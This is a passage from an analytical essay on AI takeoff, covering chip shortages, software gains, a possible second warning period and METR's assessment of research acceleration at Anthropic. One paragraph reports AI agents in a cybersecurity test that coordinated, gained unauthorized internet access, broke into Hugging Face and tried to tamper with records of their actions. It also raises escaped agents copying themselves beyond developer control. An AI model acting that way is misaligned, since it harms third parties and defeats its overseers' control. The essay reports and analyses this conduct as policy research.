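| H100 equivalents per megawatt | About 480 | About 1,160 |
| Planned power | 351 megawatts in early 2028 | 1,531 megawatts in 2027 |

Horinger will not catch up with Colossus 2 soon. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building started operating in June 2025. A new building there takes about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation. In August 2026 only one building was at an early stage of construction, and Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents when that building opens in February 2028. If Colossus 2's compute grows in line with its planned power, Horinger will still have only about 8% as much.

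China is mainly short of chips, so faster construction would not remove its delay. Huawei's output is limited most by high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two ratios puts Nvidia's total compute output at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, so the gap only halves despite Huawei's improvement in memory.

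A takeoff that needed a million H100 equivalents could therefore start immediately at an American company, but a Chinese company might need years to get the chips. The delay would be shorter if better algorithms reduced the number of chips required, since Chinese researchers could use those algorithms too.

Trade could shorten it much more suddenly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those chips would provide as much computing power as about 37 sites the size of Horinger today. Chinese companies would still need buildings with power for the chips, but would no longer have to wait for Huawei to make them.

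The United Arab Emirates shows how much access to foreign chips matters. It has no chip industry comparable to China's, but Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's Stargate site there, owned by the Emirati company G42, will have two million H100 equivalents by January 2028. That is 14 times the computing capacity Epoch projects for Horinger a month later.

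## When software gains run out and hardware matters again

A company with enough chips can start a takeoff by improving its software, without waiting for new chips. But there is a limit to how much software can get out of each chip. As those gains run out, further progress requires better chips or more of them, so it again has to wait for construction. That delay could give people a second period of warning, between the software takeoff and a later one driven by hardware.

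### Why the gains end

Software gains must eventually run out, since no program could make a pocket calculator do the work of a top scientist. Forethought estimates how far software is from its limits by comparing AI training with human learning. The human brain does about 10^24 calculations over a lifetime of learning. If the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28 calculations to train, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than the brain. The brain is probably far from the limit too. By the rules of thumb for language models, it gets much too little data for its size, and a human AI researcher spends much of that learning on unrelated subjects. Allowing for such gains, Forethought thinks software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI research is fully automated.

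The upper part of this range is mostly guesswork. For comparison, the disputed 22,000-fold gain once credited to algorithms between 2012 and 2023 is a little over four orders of magnitude. Ord lists several lower ceilings that could stop an explosion early. For example, neural networks may be far less efficient than the best possible design, or the training data may lack knowledge people have never put into words.

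Progress would start to slow long before software reached its limit. In Forethought's simulation, *r*, the returns to research effort, falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the limit. Progress slows once *r* drops below 1, which happens after a fraction 1 − 1/*r* of the doublings to the limit, where *r* is the starting value. The table applies this formula to a limit 12 orders of magnitude away.

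| *r* at full automation | Gain before progress starts to slow |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 orders of magnitude |
| 1.33 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3.6 | 8.7 |

Forethought's central estimate for *r* is 1.2, and its range implies roughly a one-in-four chance that *r* starts above 2. The steady fall in *r* is a simplification, and Forethought says it could be too aggressive or too conservative. Progress may also still be very fast after it starts to slow. If full automation makes software progress eight times as fast, progress will still be several times today's pace well after the peak.

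A shortage of compute for experiments could end the acceleration sooner. If extra researchers cannot replace that compute (σ below 1), research effort hits a ceiling while software still has plenty of room to improve. New chips then both run more AI systems and allow the experiments that restart software progress. If software has instead reached its physical limit, new chips add only their own computing power.

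Without further software gains, effective compute grows only as fast as the stock of chips. At 2.2-fold growth a year, a tenfold gain takes almost three years. A software takeoff might deliver a 1,000-fold gain within a year, but the next 1,000-fold gain would then take almost nine years unless AI also sped up hardware growth.

### How much room each loop has

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate how far each of their three feedback loops could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

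| Loop | Room to improve | Chance of accelerating on its own | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 orders of magnitude | About 50% | Training new models (months) |
| Chip technology | About 6 | About 65% | Adopting the technology and printing the chips (many months) |
| Chip production | About 5 | About 80% | Building factories (years) |

Their summary gives 13 for software instead of 12, but these numbers are too rough for the difference to matter. If capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have recently, the software loop has room for about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better chip technology would add about two more.

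Only about two of the six orders of magnitude for chip technology are available with the current kind of chip. The rest would require getting close to Landauer's limit, a physical bound on how little energy ordinary computing can use. The five orders of magnitude for chip production assume energy captured on Earth, and collecting all the Sun's output would add nine more.

The hardware loops are slower but more likely to accelerate. Each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Those inputs include equipment as well as researchers, so AI labor alone would achieve less, but the returns could fall a long way and still exceed one doubling per doubling of inputs. In chip production, twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories, as long as raw materials don't run short. Any improvement in the robots then makes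 the loop accelerate.

The loops also strengthen each other. Suppose a doubling of AI research produces 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of chip performance. With either loop alone, progress would slow down. But both gains increase the number of AI researchers a company can run, so together they produce 1.3 doublings for each doubling of research, and progress accelerates. A stalled software takeoff could therefore resume once AI-designed chips arrive.

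In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model these links across the whole economy. In their model, growth eventually becomes explosive if AI takes over just 13% of the tasks in every sector. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in producing final goods, because diminishing returns have been much weaker in hardware than elsewhere.

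The economists calculate the 13% figure by assuming that tasks only humans can do never slow down the rest, an assumption they consider unrealistic. They find that automating new tasks fast enough could overcome such bottlenecks. Even without bottlenecks, an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to explode. The model is therefore better evidence that hardware research matters than that an explosion is close.

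### The bumpy and rapid scenarios

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe two ways a software takeoff could give way to progress driven by hardware. In the "bumpy" scenario, software progress is rapid but slows after about three orders of magnitude. The hardware loops then start somewhat slowly, because factories still cause delays, but eventually become extremely fast. In the "rapid" scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI can greatly shorten the hardware delays, so the hardware loops take over before anyone notices a slowdown.

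Only the bumpy scenario has a clear second period of warning. In the rapid one, software and hardware progress merge into a single takeoff, and anyone who planned to act during the pause would never see one. (In the gradual scenario, software never takes off on its own, so there is only the original construction delay.)

According to the earlier table, progress starts to slow after three orders of magnitude if *r* begins at about 1.3, and after six if it begins at 2. Both values are well within Forethought's range. The odds of a pause are therefore too uncertain for a government to count on one, especially since software could keep improving quickly for some time after the rate of improvement peaks.

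Chips for data centers already under construction could also make the pause less distinct. The data centers that companies had started by June 2026 were due, within 22 months, to quadruple the compute at the sites Epoch AI tracks. If a software takeoff stalled during such a boom, new chips would keep arriving and progress would continue more slowly. If the next big advance needed only four times as many chips, it would not have to wait for a new factory.

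### How long the second period would last

Suppose the next advance needs a new chip factory, which would ordinarily take four years to build and bring to full output. If AI makes every part of the work ten times as fast, the factory takes just under five months. If design and planning take up two of the four years, and AI speeds up only those two years by that much, the factory takes about 2.2 years.

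| Share of the four years that AI speeds up | That share goes 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 26 months | 24 months |
| 80% | 13 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 9 months | 5 months |
| All of it | 5 months | 2 weeks |

As AI improves, the total time is soon determined by the work it cannot speed up. In the top row, making AI ten times better at design and planning saves only another two months. Forecasters should therefore focus more on how much of the work is pouring concrete, installing machines and waiting for tests than on how well AI can plan.

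That physical share may well be more than half. In the earlier example of a company ordering ten times its compute, the four years were 30 months of construction and 18 months of installing machines and raising output. A company copying an existing factory has already done most of the design. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* argues instead that research, design and coordination may hold back complex equipment more than physical production does. It points out that skilled labor makes up a large part, and often most, of the value of such equipment. But labor's share of the cost doesn't show how long production takes, since most of a machine's price may come from engineering finished years ago, and a buyer still has to wait for someone to assemble it.

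Once the factory is finished, it still has to make the chips, and someone has to install them. At the ordinary speeds in the same example, these two steps add nine months, so five months becomes 14 and 26 becomes 35.

The length of the pause depends on when the company orders the factory. Suppose it does so on the day AI takes over its research, and software progress stalls eight months later. If AI speeds up only half the work, the factory is ready in month 26, 18 months after the stall. A government that took six months to recognize the stall would have a year left. If AI speeds up everything tenfold from the start, the factory is ready in month 5, before software has stalled, and there is no second period unless making and installing the chips takes long enough to create one.

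### AI in chip design, construction and robotics

Chip design is the easiest part of hardware work to speed up, because designers work on computers and existing factories can often make a new design right away. The first gains after a software stall could therefore come from making better chips in existing factories, which would take less time than building a new one. Chan and colleagues point out that better chips already power better chip design tools. This feedback loop has run for decades without an explosion, but people have done an essential share of the work, and AI could take over much more of it.

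Other parts of chip research will be harder to speed up. Ord estimates that developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips, would take decades. Much of this time goes into physical experiments and precision machinery. Computing power per dollar has recently doubled about every two years. At that pace, the hundredfold improvement left in current chip technology would take 13 years. Research ten times as fast would cut that to about 16 months, but only if factories could adopt each improvement as quickly as AI found it.

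AI could raise construction output by directing human workers, even before robots are ready. In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the best manual workers are perhaps two to six times as productive as average ones. Constant expert instruction could close much of that gap. It would have eased TSMC's shortage of skilled installers in Arizona, but it would do little about permits or the wait for equipment.

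Robots already have much of the necessary strength and precision. AI Frontiers notes that industrial arms have been more precise and forceful than human arms for over half a century, and that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s. The industrial arms could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. Newer systems are trained on recordings of people operating machines remotely. They can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers, but they are still far from being able to install a lithography machine.

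Cost is unlikely to limit the use of robots once they can do the work. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker and ran around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Supply is a bigger problem, because the world has few autonomous robots today and the machine tools for making more are also scarce. The first factories of the second period would therefore depend mostly on human builders.

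### The industrial explosion

If AI and robots eventually do all physical work, robots can build the factories that make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar call the resulting growth the "industrial explosion". They expect it to start after the intelligence explosion and go more slowly, since robots are improving more slowly than AI and take longer to build their successors.

"The Industrial Explosion" divides the growth of physical production into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, and physical output rises perhaps tenfold as workers become more productive, firms organize themselves better and more people move into manual jobs. In the second, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. In the third, microscopic machines copy themselves, which they could do faster than robots because small objects are generally faster to build than large ones.

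The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar think a doubling could take about a year with abundant AI labor but today's physical technology. AI Frontiers' estimate from industry data is similar, and is still well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Judging by how costs fall in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each. The next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each, so the number of robots grows 512-fold in a little over five years, instead of the nine years it would take at the initial rate.

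The start would be slower than these figures suggest, because today's economy is not set up to build robots. In an AI Frontiers simulation that begins with existing industry, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. AI companies could grow faster than this for a while by outbidding other users of electricity and machinery, but rising prices and new power plants would be hard for outsiders to miss.

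One reader of *The industrial explosion* objected that robot factories need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar as soon as demand rose. AI Frontiers argues that mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would barely slow growth. It also argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. These replies address cost and labor better than time, since an affordable mine can still take years to open.

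Another reader pointed out that a solar-powered factory cannot copy itself faster than its panels collect the energy needed to make new panels, which takes on the order of a year with current technology. A third replied that duckweed, a small water plant, doubles within days on sunlight, so no law of physics requires a wait that long. Both can be right, because the estimate is for today's panels and could fall as the technology improves.

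Others thought the estimates were much too slow. One suspected that a superintelligent AI might need only a laboratory and a few days to create nanotechnology, which would make the slower stages irrelevant. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that such claims are weak because people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but rarely about how difficult a particular technology would be to build. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the wider debate and concludes that explosive growth is plausible, but that high confidence is unwarranted while questions about regulation and physical bottlenecks remain open.

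The estimate of a year or two for early doublings has the best support, since two different methods produce it and it doesn't depend on new technology. Estimates of days or weeks depend on analogies with insects and plants, or on inventions that nobody has designed. If the early doublings do take a year or more, an industrial explosion would begin with a long and visible build-up, though each later doubling would leave less time to react.

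### If the dangerous abilities come first

The main objection to relying on a second period is that it may begin too late. Even in the bumpy scenario, AI starts at the level of top AI researchers, and its effective compute then grows 1,000-fold before the stall, which is about three years of progress at the recent rate. Forethought expects AI to be far beyond human experts in many fields by then. After a million-fold gain, the 30,000 AI researchers in its example would become 30 million superhuman ones, each thinking four times as fast as before and all running on chips that already exist.

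Some dangers do not require superhuman AI. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately instead coordinated through an improvised message board. They gained unauthorized internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. More capable agents that escaped this way might set up copies outside their developer's control, and a later shortage of chip factories would not restore that control.

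The objection is weaker for dangers that depend on industry. Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, specialized materials and regulatory approval take time. An AI might design a new weapon during the software takeoff, but a country would still need factories to mass-produce it. A pause would also give safety researchers time to study AI systems that were no longer changing every few weeks, and to use those systems in their own work. This would help only if people still controlled the systems and could trust the results.

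The second period also affects who holds power. During a software takeoff, power lies with whoever owns the chips and the best algorithms, most likely one or a few American companies. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use such a takeoff to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect that once progress depends on better chips, the leader will need the companies that make chips and chipmaking equipment, many of which are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Mining, construction and energy companies also gain influence if progress depends on building many more factories.

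These countries and companies could then set conditions they had no power to set during the software takeoff. Their position would be strongest early in the pause, before the leader had used its AI to find substitutes or built enough factories at home. But they would have to realize in time that their machines had become the limit on AI progress, and resist pressure from a government with far better AI than their own.

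Spreading power more widely does not guarantee a safer outcome. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think a takeoff that needs the whole industrial base is more likely to involve China and the Gulf states, which can expand industry quickly and have fewer rules restricting them. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to build advanced AI and still achieve industrial dominance. If physical output doubles every year, a country that starts building two years before an equal rival will have four times the rival's output. A pause would give the leading country's neighbors time to prepare, but it would also give its rivals time to catch up.

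## Telling which kind of acceleration is under way

A government can count on a construction delay only if it knows that progress is limited by the supply of chips. It can't determine this from test results alone, because more chips and better software both make models improve faster. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let outside evaluators search its internal data for the cause of an acceleration. That search is the best test so far of how early the signs appear and how much can be learned from them.

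### Signs in public and inside the companies

| Sign | Who sees it first | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and building sites | Local officials and anyone with satellite images | What the chips will do |
| Power contracts | Utilities and regulators | When the site will be full |
| Chip orders and shipments | Suppliers | Which company will use the chips |
| Company accounts | Investors, once a quarter | How much of the spending speeds up research |
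| Efficiency gains from new methods | The company's researchers | Whether the gains hold in larger models |
| Share of research done by AI | The company's managers | Whether the remaining human work holds everything up |
| Division of compute between uses | The company and some of its cloud suppliers | How much the extra experiments achieve |
| Scores of unreleased models | The company and any evaluators it invites | Whether chips or software raised them |

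Permits, power contracts and chip orders usually appear months or years before new chips run. The internal signs in the lower half of the table appear only when research is already speeding up. A company that moves existing chips from serving customers to research needs no permit and places no order, so people watching construction would miss the change.

Outsiders can test released models, but the tests become less useful as the models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's test suite, nobody could tell whether an apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several public measures, starting around the 2024 release of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. But it warns that progress may not have sped up as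 much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

### Splitting progress into its parts

Because gains from chips and software multiply, their orders of magnitude add. Suppose a company's effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, with half an order of magnitude from chips and half from software, and now grows 100-fold a year, or two orders of magnitude. If chips still contribute half an order of magnitude, software must contribute one and a half, three times as much as before. If chips now contribute one and a half, software progress has not sped up, and the acceleration will last only as long as the extra chips keep arriving.

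This calculation requires each model's training compute and a measure of capability that rises in step with the orders of magnitude of effective compute, which benchmark scores do only roughly.

The software part then has to be split again by cause. Software progress can speed up because AI does more of the work, the company has hired more people, it runs more experiments, or someone had an unusually good idea. Only the first suggests a feedback loop that could continue on a fixed stock of chips. If the speedup came from more experiments, the company could still need new chips to sustain it.

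### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts both splits. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at the company from August 12 to October 29. The team held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team worked from records and did not itself test the unreleased models.

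| What METR estimated | Central figure | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times | 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times | Two competing explanations |
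| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% | A guess, with substantial uncertainty |

The benchmark figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Brinsa, its 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of these analyses fit about equally well. That wider range better reflects how much the public data can show.

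METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. It attributes much of the change in late 2025 to factors other than AI, but most of the current acceleration to AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it soon could.

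Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to tell a software-only takeoff from a compute-bound one. The public figures support some acceleration, but the doubling depends more on METR's judgment, and Brinsa notes that the METR team was not unanimous.

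### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so software must account for the whole doubling. Software progress would then be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
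2. Research labor and experiment compute matter about equally, and their contributions multiply. With no extra experiment compute, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, keeping it up takes more labor than reaching it did, so Cotra arrives at about 10 times.

She stresses that the figure is very uncertain. It describes an increase in speed, as if each researcher did ten days of work every day. Employing ten times as many researchers would achieve less than that, because they would duplicate some work and spend time coordinating.

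Step 2 assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, is exactly 1. The table gives the labor speed-up needed for other values of σ, using Whitfill and Wu's formula with equal weights and no extra experiment compute.

| σ | Software progress 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Unlimited | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.7 | 5.4 | 12 | 26 |
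| 0.83 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.1 |

Cotra finds it encouraging that Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times from their best internal models. But after accounting for step 3, that figure fits a σ of 0.7 as well as a σ of 1. The measurement is also weak, since Brinsa reports that it came from informal emoji polls of staff and that METR treated it as very loose evidence.

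Earlier estimates were much lower. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, inferred from similar figures that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive. Respondents to a survey that METR published in May estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* described even a fourfold speed-up of all staff work as very unlikely when Anthropic's Mythos model was new. Models improved a lot between the spring and October, but a rise from two or three times to ten in about half a year would be remarkable.

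### AI labor or more experiments?

The doubling should be evidence about σ, since a severe shortage of experiment compute would have prevented it. Davidson (2026) makes this argument in *Updates from METR report*, reasoning that labor sped up while compute kept growing at its old rate, and progress still roughly doubled. That rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument, though experiments could still become the limit later.

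Tadepalli (2026) disputes the premise in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a sensible company gives them more compute for the tests. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is separate from the compute used for experiments.

Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and experiment compute stays the same, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples experiment compute, progress becomes four times as fast, and AI labor accounts for 55% of the speed-up, measured in orders of magnitude. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions gives 44% for AI labor and 36% for research compute.

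Some of the interviews fit this account. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, quotes another researcher who feels "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic could get extra research compute at a constant price. In the 2026 shortage, it would have had to outbid other buyers or take chips from its own customers and training runs. Anthropic's compute costs grew almost fourfold in a year, and most of the spending went to research. But research compute explains an acceleration only if it grew faster after October 2025 than before, and we can't tell whether it did from a single year's growth.

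The two accounts have opposite implications for warning time. If Davidson is right about compute, AI labor has already doubled progress without an unusual increase in compute, and a software-only takeoff becomes more plausible. If Tadepalli is right, labor and experiments grew together, which is possible at any σ, even near 0. A company cut off from new chips might then lose most of its acceleration.

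The lower benchmark estimate doesn't determine σ, even if labor caused the entire speed-up. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast and software used to contribute half of it, software progress is 1.8 times as fast. At a σ of 0.5, a ninefold labor speed-up would produce this increase. Research effort would then be close to its ceiling of 2, so further AI labor would add little.

METR's finding of no bottleneck does not settle the matter either, because it concerns a company whose supply of chips is growing quickly. Training runs were growing too, and Davidson points out that some of the new algorithms may have worked only because of the larger scale. He treats METR's finding as some evidence against this. Overall, he updated strongly toward early automation of AI research but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion afterward.

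### A single step or a lasting change

The acceleration might also be a one-time change that has little to do with AI doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) observes that OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then followed a straight line. Anthropic's scores did the same in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later. In that case, the industry as a whole would have sped up once, with the lead passing from one company to the other.

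This would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers are included, and it fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate, whereas a feedback loop should make them curve upward.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also matches the data well. Hiring is another candidate, since two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it. dprkay still thinks the current pace is about double, but suspects that it was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

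Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased internal models are hard to reconcile with that explanation, so an outsider who saw only public scores would have had a reasonable case for doing nothing.

A second company has since shown a similar sign. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, which measure how badly each one predicts text from OpenAI's own code. This error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the models before any reasoning training, so late adoption of that technique cannot be the cause. But larger training runs also reduce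 the error, so without knowing how much compute each model used, we can't tell whether the faster decline came from chips or software.

### Forecasts moved by a year or more

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, revised its forecasts five days after METR's report. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and puts this five months ahead of the scenario. Counting only 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 also gives about 1.7.

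The forecasters focus on the "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Now all of the forecasters think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

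| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported labor speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

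The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods use the same inputs, including Anthropic's self-reports and METR's estimate. The last method also relies on a small, extreme part of the model's results, because it keeps only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave under a 4% chance of that speed-up by November. Either this unlikely outcome really is happening, or the model is wrong in some way that also affects its new date. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

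Others changed their forecasts less. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. Mowshowitz worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027, even though noisy data and small differences in the rate of acceleration can shift such dates a lot. Davidson is also less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will keep accelerating. He adds that even without further acceleration, full automation would make progress two to three times as fast, a pace he thinks society could not handle.

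### How late the sign came

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's benchmark scores begin to rise faster |
| May 2026 | METR criticizes Anthropic's earlier risk report for overlooking acceleration before full automation |
| July 15, 2026 | Anthropic's models may already have crossed its early warning threshold |
| August 2026 | Anthropic tells the public that AI is speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
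| November 5, 2026 | METR publishes its assessment |

The public learned of the change about 13 months after it began. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because a new trend becomes visible only after several models. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 as Anthropic added internal models to the data.

Secrecy accounts for another part of the delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July 15 models had already crossed the threshold, although METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The private version of the August report put the speed-up just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Outsiders waited almost four months after July 15 to learn this. In the earlier 17-month illustration, the pace goes from double to tenfold in less than eight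 months, so a delay of almost four months would use up about half of the remaining warning time.

Many people changed their minds only when an independent group confirmed what the companies had been telling them. Mowshowitz had not expected METR's findings to surprise anyone, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar acceleration for months. But companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress when they are about to sell shares and to play it down when they face regulation. Their statements are therefore poor evidence for a government to act on, even when they are true.

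METR's May 2026 review found that Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence and recommended that the company report more leading indicators. Given the two splits described above, the most useful figures would be training compute for each model, experiment compute, the number of researchers, the share of research done by AI, and each model's scores on the day most employees get access to it. Monthly figures from before and after October 2025 would show whether experiment compute sped up along with labor, the main point on which Davidson and Tadepalli disagree.

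Companies could give such figures to a regulator in confidence, which would answer Anthropic's objection that publication helps its rivals. For now, even an invited evaluator sees only what the company agrees to show. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through, before METR reached a conclusion.

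## What limits on chips can achieve in each case

A government can limit the supply of new AI chips or limit what companies do with the chips they already have. Limiting supply gains time only while a takeoff needs more chips to continue.

### A two-year halt to new chips

Suppose a company has 1% of the chips it needs to reach the sufficiency point, the point at which its installed chips can run and sustain automated AI research. Its stock of chips has been growing 2.2-fold a year. A government then stops all deliveries of AI chips for two years. The table shows how long the company takes to reach the sufficiency point.

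| Chips at the start | Yearly fall in the number needed | Wait without the halt | Wait with the halt | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the number needed | None | 5.8 years | 7.8 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the number needed | 3-fold | 2.4 years | 3.3 years | 10 months |
| 1% of the number needed | 10-fold | 1.5 years | 2.0 years | 6 months |
| Enough | Any | None | None | None |

The halt gains the full two years only if better software doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, for example because useful experiments can't be made smaller. Otherwise, researchers keep lowering that number toward what they already have, even though no new chips arrive.

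If the company already has enough chips, the halt gains nothing. In the earlier 17-month calculation, which assumed no new chips, progress would reach ten times today's pace seven months before the halt ended.

A ban on new orders or building projects would be weaker than this, because those already committed would still go ahead. With so many projects already under way in 2026, a two-year ban on new ones would have little effect until it was nearly over.

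After the sufficiency point, a government has to remove chips or restrict their use. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an essay on LessWrong, argues for getting rid of the chips and the factories that make them, which goes further than Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centers. Removing the chips could work in either kind of takeoff, but it would end every ordinary use of them. Most proposals would restrict how chips are used instead.

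### What builds up during a halt

If factories stop making AI chips, the world's supply doesn't grow during the halt. If only data center construction stops, chips can pile up in warehouses or go to other countries. If a government stops only training and research, companies keep buying chips to serve customers and can move all of them to research when the halt ends.

If a two-year halt applies only to research, a stock of compute growing 2.2-fold a year becomes 4.8 times as large by the end. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about four months after the halt. The government would gain two years before the takeoff but lose about eight months during it, when it most needs time to react.

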